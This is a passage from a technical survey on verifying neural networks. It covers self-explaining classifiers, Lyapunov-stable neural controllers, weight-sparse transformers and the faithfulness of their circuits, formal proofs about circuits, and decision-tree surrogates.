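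The explanations on MNIST may be short partly because the network is robust. When the attack can change 98.6% of the pixels, the training is close to ordinary adversarial training, and on a locally robust network even an empty explanation is sufficient. When Bassan, Eliav and Gur blacked out the pixels outside the explanation instead of attacking them, the explanations grew to 23.7% of the image and accuracy fell by 1.26 points.

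On text, the explanations were longer but more reliable than those of the other methods. For film reviews, the self-explaining network kept 29% of the words and was faithful for 98.1% of reviews when the remaining words were replaced by a neutral mask. SIS performed similarly, with 23% and 97.9%. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the self-explaining network kept 39% of the words and was faithful in 95.9% of cases, compared with 13% and 49.3% for SIS. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on both tasks.

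None of these explanations comes with a proof, because the network learns to propose sets that are usually sufficient, and the set it proposes for a new input may not be. The faithfulness figures for images are upper bounds, since a stronger attack might succeed where PGD failed. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to check each explanation. This takes one extra run of the network if the remaining features are set to a fixed baseline, or a verification query if they can take any value within a radius.

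The proposed set is still a good place to start, because on MNIST it has only about 11 pixels on average. If a verifier confirms that these pixels are sufficient, trying to remove each of them takes about 11 more queries, instead of the 784 needed when starting from the whole image. If the verifier finds a counterexample, one can add pixels to the set and check again. But sufficient subset training does not speed up the individual queries, so the network may also need stable ReLUs or training on proved bounds before a verifier can answer them.

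## Training controllers together with their proofs

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and sets how hard to push. It does this many times a second, and each push changes the next state it reads. If the controller is a neural network, local robustness at a few states is weak evidence of how the system will behave over hundreds of steps. Engineers want to know that the system will settle at its target from every state in some region. A verifier can prove this if training produces a second function, called a Lyapunov function, alongside the controller.

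### Lyapunov functions

Let $x_t$ be the state at step $t$, let $\pi$ be the controller, and let $f$ be a model of the machine, so that $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$. A Lyapunov function $V$ gives each state a number, rather like an energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and at every state in a region $S$ it satisfies

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. If the system also never leaves $S$, then $V$ shrinks towards zero along every trajectory that starts there, and the state approaches the target. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a hundred steps reduce $V$ to less than 0.003% of its initial value.

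The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system settles, and $S$ is proved to lie within it. The condition compares each state only with the next one, so the verifier doesn't have to follow trajectories. It checks the condition for all states in $S$ in a single query.

### An example in one dimension

Suppose the state is one number with target 0, and

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + 0.1\,u_t,$$

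where $u_t$ is the push from a motor and lies between −4 and 4. Without a push, the state grows by 20% per step. Take $V(x) = x^2$, which falls exactly when the next state is closer to zero.

1. Try the controller $u = -x$. The next state is $1.1x$, so at $x = 1$ the value of $V$ rises from 1 to 1.21. This state is a counterexample.
2. Strengthen the controller to $u = -3x$. The next state is $0.9x$, and $V$ falls by 19% per step.
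3. Check the motor's limit. The push reaches −4 at $x = 4/3$, and beyond that the next state is $1.2x - 0.4$, which is smaller than $x$ only if $x < 2$. From 2.5 the state moves to 2.6, and no controller can prevent this, because the motor is already at full power.

By symmetry, $V$ falls for every nonzero $x$ between −2 and 2, so the system settles from every state in that range. If $V$ must fall by at least 10% per step, the range shrinks to about ±1.59.

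A verifier has to reach this conclusion from bounds. For $x$ between 1 and 1.2, the next state is between 0.9 and 1.08, so interval arithmetic cannot rule out that $V$ rises from 1 to 1.17. Splitting the interval at 1.1 is enough to show that $V$ decreases. On the first half, $V$ is at least 1 before the step and at most 0.98 after it. On the second half, $V$ is at least 1.21 before the step and at most 1.17 after it.

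A piece from $a$ to $b$ passes only if $0.9b < a$, so the pieces must get smaller as they approach zero. Getting ten times closer to zero takes another 22 pieces, and no finite number of pieces reaches zero. Verifiers therefore often leave out a small neighbourhood of the target or allow a small tolerance there.

### Training on counterexamples

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. For $V$ they use either a quadratic function or a small network $\phi$ in the form

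$$V(x) = |\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)| + \lVert(\epsilon I + R^\top R)(x - x^*)\rVert_1,$$

where $x^*$ is the target, $R$ is a trainable matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Whatever the weights, this is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so only the decrease needs a proof. The training loop is as follows.

1. Choose a box $B$ around the target and a threshold $\rho$. The candidate region $S$ is the part of the box where $V < \rho$.
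2. Start from random states in the box and use a PGD attack to move them to where they violate the condition most.
3. Add these counterexamples to the training set.
4. Adjust the controller and $V$ to reduce the violations on all the states collected so far.
5. Repeat, gradually enlarging the box.
6. After training, run the verifier on the whole box and search for the largest $\rho$ that passes.

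Step 4 also includes a loss term that enlarges the region, because training could otherwise satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing. As with the image classifiers, an ℓ1 penalty makes verification easier. Earlier versions of this loop called an SMT or MILP solver in every round to find counterexamples, but Yang and colleagues found that the attacks, which take much less computation, were enough.

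They also changed the query. Their verifier checks that at every state in $B$, either $V \ge \rho$, or $V$ falls by the required amount and the next state is still in $B$. Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box. In the example above, that is impossible for a box from −3 to 3, because of states such as 2.5. It was also impossible in practice for a simulated quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane, where attacks found counterexamples throughout training.

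The new query also allows the region to extend to the edges of the box. Suppose the state has two dimensions, $V$ is the squared distance from the target, and every step moves the state 10% closer. In a square with sides of length 2, the new query verifies the whole square, with an area of 4, while the earlier methods verify only the inscribed circle, with an area of 3.14.

### Training on bounds over the whole region

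Networks trained only against attacks can still have loose bounds, so *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses certified training. The method splits the operating region during training because a single bound over the entire region would be far too loose.

1. Cut the region into tens of thousands of small boxes.
2. For each box, compute a proved upper limit on the violation, and penalise the networks if it is above zero.
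3. After each epoch, halve every box whose limit is still above zero, along the dimension that lowers the loss most.
4. When training ends, pass the boxes to the verifier as its starting point.

The loss also includes a small term for counterexamples and one for the size of the region. The table compares the two methods, which both use controllers with only 8 neurons per hidden layer. The largest Lyapunov networks have hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8 neurons. Region sizes are volumes in state space, so they are comparable only within a row.

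| System | State dimensions | Verification time, counterexamples | Verification time, bounds | Same, starting from training boxes | Region, counterexamples | Region, bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
| Car following a path | 2 | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 3.3 | 54.4 |
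| Quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the two rows with limited sensors, a third network estimates the full state from the sensor readings. The query then covers every combination of true state and estimation error, so it has more dimensions.

Training on bounds gave larger regions and faster verification in every row. The region in the last row is 164 times as large, but in eight dimensions that means about 1.9 times as wide in each, and it still fills only about 0.1% of the box. In that row, the verifier finished within 12 hours only when it started from the boxes made during training, so part of the saving comes from moving work into training.

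Training on bounds took 2 hours for this system, compared with 7.5 minutes on counterexamples, but the total time fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours. For the quadrotor with full state information, the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours, but the proved region was also much larger.

### Later methods

Both methods can fail when training is repeated with a different random seed. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, ran each one with five seeds. Depending on the task, success rates ranged from 60% to 100% for counterexample training and from 20% to 100% for training on bounds, which did worst on a cart balancing a pole.

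Their own method first trains on states from both inside and outside the estimated region of attraction, and enlarges the box to follow trajectories that settle. It then removes counterexamples. This succeeded with every seed and gave much larger regions, about 330 times as large for the cart and pole. But the evidence was weaker for the larger systems. The verifier proved the result for systems with two and four dimensions. With six dimensions, the evidence was mainly that attacks found no violation. With twelve, longer attacks often still found violations, and the evidence was that more than a million simulated trajectories all settled.

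Simulation is a much weaker test than an attack. When Li and colleagues skipped the second stage for the cart and pole, every simulated trajectory settled, but attacks found a violation with every seed. The violations show that the Lyapunov functions were wrong, so they could not prove the controllers safe, although the controllers may have been.

They also treated time as continuous, which makes verification harder because the condition multiplies the slope of $V$ by the system's velocity, and products are difficult to bound tightly. The proof for the cart and pole took 21 hours. The proof for the six-dimensional quadrotor took 58 hours and showed only that the system never leaves a certain set, not that it settles.

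Another approach builds more of the proof into the network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, tested a design that keeps $V$ between two multiples of the squared distance from the target. On the pendulum, the design with a 177-parameter controller passed verification on the first attempt for all five seeds, while an ordinary ReLU network needed 5.4 rounds on average. The average size of the proved region was 132, compared with 40 for the ReLU network and 60 for a simple quadratic function.

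Shi and colleagues had proved a region of 505 for the same pendulum and box. The query probably explains part of the difference, since Ledesma Martin and Pauli still require $V$ to fall throughout the box. They then verified successive rings outside the box without retraining, which enlarged the region to 821 on average. For the car following a path, however, the quadratic function gave the largest region after this extension (56 against 24), so a neural Lyapunov function is not always worth the extra work.

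*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) relaxes the condition itself, replacing the one-step condition with one that covers several steps, so $V$ may rise for a while.

### Why proofs for a whole region are feasible here

The verifier can split the input region directly because a state has few dimensions. Cutting each dimension into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for a pendulum and 100 million for an eight-dimensional system, but $10^{784}$ for an MNIST image. For the quadrotor with lidar, the verifier went through 2.7 billion boxes, about as many as if each dimension were cut into 15 pieces. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is why none of these methods has a full proof for a system with more than eight dimensions.

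The networks are also tiny, so computing bounds for one box takes very little time, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of boxes at once. Some researchers simplify the controller further by extracting a decision tree from it and verifying the tree.

A controller's specification is also clearer than an image classifier's. An engineer can write "the system settles at this state" as a formula, but nobody has a formula for which images show a cat. One proof, completed before deployment, covers every state the system later reaches within the verified region, while an image classifier needs a new verification query for each image.

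### What the proof assumes

The proof is about the model $f$, so its guarantee may not hold for a real machine that behaves differently. Suppose the motor in the one-dimensional example has worn out and can push with a force of only 3. The system then settles only from states between −1.5 and 1.5, so it diverges from 1.8, a state that was proved safe.

Disturbances have a similar effect. If wind can shift the state by up to 0.05 per step, $V$ is certain to fall only when the distance from zero is between 0.5 and 1.75. The proved range shrinks, and the system settles only to within 0.5 of the target.

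A verifier can allow for such disturbances by treating them as extra inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give a verification query that covers disturbances up to a known size. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) also covers bounded errors in the model, and *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains one controller for a range of physical parameters. Each extra input adds a dimension to the verification problem, and someone still has to choose the right limits for it.

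The simulated quadrotor with lidar has exact sensor readings, and only its starting state is uncertain. Most of the models advance in steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds, and their proofs don't cover what happens between steps.

Leaving out the neighbourhood of the target also weakens the conclusion. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that the proof may then show only that the system stays near the target, not that it converges to it. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method that includes this neighbourhood. Rounding matters most near the target, because $V$ decreases so little there. The report on *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* notes that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers run the networks with limited precision.

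The excluded neighbourhood can also hide a programming error. Yang and colleagues found one in code that Wu and colleagues had released in 2023 for a six-dimensional aircraft model. The code should have skipped only states in which all six values were within 0.1 of zero, but it skipped every state in which any of them was. In a box from −1 to 1 in each dimension, that left out 47% of the volume instead of one millionth. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not train a controller for this system with it.

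## Training language models with sparse, readable circuits

Engineers can write a formula for what a controller should do, but nobody has such a formula for most of a language model's tasks. Researchers therefore often ask which few parts of the network perform a task and how they do it. The answer consists of a circuit, which is a small part of the network that performs the task by itself, and a description of what each piece of the circuit does.

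The evidence for a circuit usually comes from experiments rather than a verifier. Researchers disable everything outside the circuit and check that the network can still do the task. Then they disable only the circuit and check that the network can no longer do it. Both tests use a sample of texts, so they prove nothing about other inputs.

### Why ordinary language models are hard to read

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and predicts the next one. Nearly all such models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is called a channel. Every layer reads some channels and adds its results back to the stream.

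There are two kinds of layers. MLP layers consist of neurons like those in earlier sections and process each token separately. Attention layers move information between tokens, using units called heads. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token up to that point. It compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values.

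In an ordinary dense transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to discourage superposition during training by leaving each neuron only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

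### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 channels.

1. Update all the weights in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Over the first half of training, gradually lower the share of weights kept from 100% to the target.

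In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A weight that has become zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The procedure leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights so that none is cut off completely. Gao and colleagues also limited how many neurons and channels could be active at once, usually to a quarter of them. They added one dense table that records which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights would not have to store this information.

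This method fixes the exact number of nonzero weights, whereas an ℓ1 penalty only pushes weights towards zero. One can therefore widen the model without adding nonzero weights, and doing so improved both its predictions and the readability of its circuits. Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse.

### Cutting out the circuit for a task

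To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then searched for the smallest circuit of nodes and edges that could do each task. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

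The search gives each node a trainable number that determines whether the node is kept, and adjusts these numbers to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes. It replaces a deleted node's value with the node's average over the training data, which is called mean ablation. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.15} \approx 86\%$ for the correct token.

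On average across the tasks, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model with the same pretraining loss (average error on ordinary text). Deleting only a task's circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

### How the model closes a quote

A small circuit may still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so others may well be harder to read.

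The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening quote. One is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects that there is a quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is always about the same, so the head attends to the opening quote wherever it is.
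3. The head copies the value to the current token. A positive value makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative one a single quote.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find such a circuit just by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

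### A description that predicted a failure

In another task, the model must predict whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues describe the mechanism in three steps.

1. A few channels detect opening brackets.
2. An attention head gives every token about the same weight, so its output is the average of this signal over the text so far. The model treats the average as the depth of the list.
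3. A second head tests whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model predicts two brackets.

An average is a poor way to count opening brackets because it also depends on the length of the list. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets in 10 tokens, an average of 0.2, and a flat list has one in 10, an average of 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and it looks flatter than the flat list.

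The description therefore predicts two ways to fool the model, and both worked. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list made the model close the list with two brackets. When a nested list was very long, the model closed it with only one. The second attack worked on the unpruned sparse model and on dense models of similar ability.

This is stronger evidence than a low loss on the task, because the search for the circuit did not use these inputs. But the description is less complete than the one for quotes. Gao and colleagues removed some seemingly redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Finding this circuit without examples of the task would probably be difficult.

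### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second at half precision, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either multiply blocks that are mostly zeros or use the slower units.

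Training is also inefficient in other ways. Computing the updates still involves multiplying two dense matrices, and the training program stores running averages for every weight, including the weights that are zero. Many neurons also stop activating during training.

Better software could narrow the efficiency gap between sparse and dense networks. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) presents a compact storage format and GPU programs for scattered sparsity in the MLP layers. But Gao and colleagues argue that part of the gap is unavoidable, because even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, leaving less room for arithmetic. They conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

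Size is another obstacle. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. More complex behaviour would also need much larger circuits. Commenting on leogao's 2025 announcement of the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

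Gao and colleagues suggest training a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for patterns that also occur in dense models. They also suggest studying a frontier model only on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those that involve deception.

### Bridges to a dense model

The second plan needs a way to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues train the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' internal values before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder from dense to sparse and a decoder from sparse to dense. Besides the ordinary language-model loss, training uses three others:

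- The encoder should predict the sparse model's values from the dense model's, and the decoder the reverse.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from there, the final prediction should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold if the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

With $L$ layers there are $2^L$ ways to mix the two models, so training covers only mixtures with a single switch.

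To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed one channel in a four-layer sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in a dense model. The channel records whether a string's opening quote is single or double. When they set the channel to a value typical of a single quote in a string that began with a double quote, the dense model became much more likely to end the string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" as one beginning with "while", had a weaker effect.

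These are only two examples, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. A circuit in the sparse model may also not exist in the dense model it stands in for, so claims about the sparse model apply to the dense one only to the extent that both compute in the same way.

### Are the circuits what the model really uses?

Drori (2026) argues in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that pruning can produce a circuit that the original model never used. Drori trained two-layer models on short stories and repeated the main experiment on three language tasks. On two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked readable, but four further tests cast doubt on whether the models used them.

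Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. The normal task is to continue a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the correct answers were "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy, although nothing in the training stories would have taught the model to do so. The normal task needed about 10 nodes.

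One head attends strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. The pruned head works only because the remaining value channels are almost zero except on names.

Some nodes behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

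A pruned circuit can behave differently from the full model on new inputs. Drori pruned the model using sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the last word refers to the first person named. Every sentence had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model gave the right answer 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced circuits that used only the second rule.

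A reader of the post suggested a possible explanation for the result on the nonsense task. Suppose that after a female name, one node raises the score for "when" by 2 and another lowers it by 2, so they cancel out in the full model. If pruning deletes the second node, the circuit predicts "when" after female names, which the full model never did. With thousands of nodes to choose from, pruning can find many such combinations.

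Normalisation can have a similar effect. Transformers rescale the residual stream before the final prediction. Pruning shrinks the values in the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what remains, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. In one model they also behaved better on sentences with two names of the same gender, but in another they behaved worse.

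Drori set deleted nodes to zero, an important difference from Gao and colleagues, who set them to their average. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Another reader, who had run similar experiments, was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, since they had usually found the opposite. This reader still thought that Drori had shown the changed roles very clearly.

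Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. This test requires the circuit to keep working when each node outside it takes any value it has on ordinary text, not only its average. It also requires the circuit to keep working when nodes inside it swap values that the explanation treats as equivalent. In early experiments, even the first requirement was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

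The objection affects some results more than others. The attack on the bracket counter worked on the unpruned model, so pruning did not create that mechanism. For the quote circuit, fixing the head's query at a constant in the full model raised the model's loss on ordinary code by only 0.000026 per token. But the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller depends on pruning across all 20 tasks. Drori recommends repeating this comparison with a more faithful method, and stresses that the results are evidence against the pruning algorithm, not against sparse training itself.

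The reader who suggested the explanation above also proposed a remedy. After pruning has chosen which nodes to keep, an adversary tries to maximize the error by choosing which of the others to disable. A circuit that depends on a convenient cancellation would fail this test. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of texts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

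Other methods for finding circuits have similar problems. Cross-layer transcoders, for example, replace a model's MLP layers with sparse approximations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which the transcoders turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

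### Reading individual weights

Circuits depend on the chosen task, and the same weight may do something different in another task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead ask when a single weight matters across all of the model's training text.

1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
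2. Give these passages to another language model, which writes short programs that try to detect when the weight matters. One program might return "true" after a speech verb such as "shouted".
3. Restore the weight only where the program returns "true", and measure how much of the damage this repairs. Then do the same for the places where it returns "false".

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only on tokens where the program returns "true" cuts that increase to 0.002, a reduction of 80%. Restoring it only on the other tokens cuts the increase to 0.009, a reduction of 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, or 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the program returns "true" for at most half of all tokens.

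The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The strictest test scores the same program on ten new text samples and requires a reliably high average.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

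Sparse training made a clear difference, and this result doesn't depend on pruning. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. The abstract's figure of 12 to 31% for sparse models is higher than that test supports. A description that passes the test specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

### Making an existing model sparse

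In a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to pretrain a new model a downside of the method, which the team accepted because it makes the circuits very clean. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid pretraining by starting from an existing dense model. They replace a weight matrix $W$ with a product of two sparse matrices:

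$$W \approx AB.$$

The columns of $A$ and the rows of $B$ define new units between the input and the output, each with only a few connections. An algorithm alternately updates $A$ and $B$ so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as $W$ on a small sample of text. Researchers can then rank the units by their effect on a task and keep the most important ones.

When replacing one matrix, this method matched the original model as well as rival methods did with less than 1% of the data, and its circuits had fewer edges. Both results held for models from GPT-2 to Qwen3.5-27B. Exact factorisations into dense matrices needed more edges, so the advantage came from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix in two.

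Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The errors accumulated, and the loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model they had pretrained with the same number of nonzero weights. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text in total, while the pretraining used 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good. On the other two, deleting the pretrained model's circuit hardly affected its performance or even improved it, while deleting the decomposed model's circuit impaired its performance.

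Obtaining sparse models this way takes much less compute, but the comparison was at about 68% sparsity, far below the 99.9% of Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The pretrained model also lacked those models' limit on active neurons. In the 27-billion-parameter model, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix.

### Limiting active neurons instead of weights

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) leaves the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active. The main model has five layers, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. For each token, only the eight most active neurons in a layer pass on their values, and the rest output zero.

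They trained 35 models on short children's stories, varying the width and the number of active neurons. If $M$ is the number of MLP neurons divided by the number of residual channels, and $K$ is the number of active neurons, the loss was roughly

$$1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}.$$

Lowering the number of active neurons $K$ raises the loss, but widening the layer can offset this. To keep the loss constant, the width $M$ must grow in proportion to $K^{-0.4}$, so going from 64 active neurons to 8 takes a layer about 2.3 times as wide. That is a small increase, but the formula comes from tiny models, and almost 23% of neurons were dead in the widest layers with $K = 8$.

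In a test of readability, a language model described what each of 100 neurons in the sparse model responded to, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than width.

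The circuits were small too. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the model's probability for the next token, and the median was 12. But each circuit explains only one prediction for one prompt, while Gao and colleagues' circuits cover a whole task. Like Drori, the researchers set all neurons outside the circuit to zero, so the same doubts about faithfulness apply.

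Some purposes may not require special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activity into simpler features.

### Do smaller circuits make proofs faster?

No published experiment appears to show that training a language model to have smaller circuits speeds up any formal proof about it. Sparse weights sped up a mixed-integer verifier for image classifiers, but in that case the whole network was sparse, and nobody had to find a circuit first.

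Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove that a circuit agrees with its network. If $f_G$ is the network and $f_C$ the circuit, they require

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ in a small region around given images. Their method works like the search for a subset-minimal sufficient reason, but it removes neurons or filters instead of input features. The table compares this with a version that only checks samples. The fourth column gives the share of the sampled circuits that met the requirement throughout the region.

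| Images | Time, samples | Time, verifier | Sampled circuits that hold | Size, samples | Size, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Most of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in the region, so the proofs were worthwhile. But the proofs took from minutes to most of an hour on small image networks. Each query includes the whole network as well as the circuit, so a smaller circuit reduces only part of the query.

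The circuit may not be minimal either. One pass of removals is enough to find a minimal sufficient reason, but not always a minimal circuit. If two parts cancel each other out, removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues show that one pass is enough, under certain conditions, if the circuit must also keep working when the parts outside it take any values they could have in the region. On CIFAR-10, proving that a circuit meets this extra requirement alone took 90 minutes on average.

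The other study comes closer to showing that understanding a network can shorten a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The obvious way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs. This takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models.

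Gross and colleagues examined the models and found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Using part of this knowledge, they could prove a lower bound by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers. This proof took about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average. A shorter proof of $2^{21}$ operations guaranteed only 70.2%. The bounds loosen because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and the proof must allow for their worst possible combination. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle in larger models.

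Their transformers had dense weights. Sparse training might help by removing some of those irregularities, but testing this would require training a sparse and a dense model to the same loss and proving the same property of both. The proof would also have to cover the whole model or show that the circuit matches it on every input in question.

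## Verifying a distilled or extracted substitute for the original network

A circuit is one possible substitute for a network. A developer can also verify a surrogate, which is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, trained or extracted to imitate the network. Training a surrogate on the network's outputs is called distillation. (Distillation can also improve certified training, but there the developer verifies the new network for its own use, not as a substitute for the original.) Fidelity measures how often, or how closely, the surrogate's outputs match the network's.

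If the substitute replaces the original network, a proof about the substitute applies directly to the model in use, but that model may perform worse than the original. If the original stays in use, the proof covers it only if someone also proves a limit on how far the two models' outputs can differ.

### Replacing a controller with a decision tree

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Decision trees are easier to verify than networks but hard to train this way. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) therefore train a network first and then use their algorithm, VIPER, to train a tree that imitates it.

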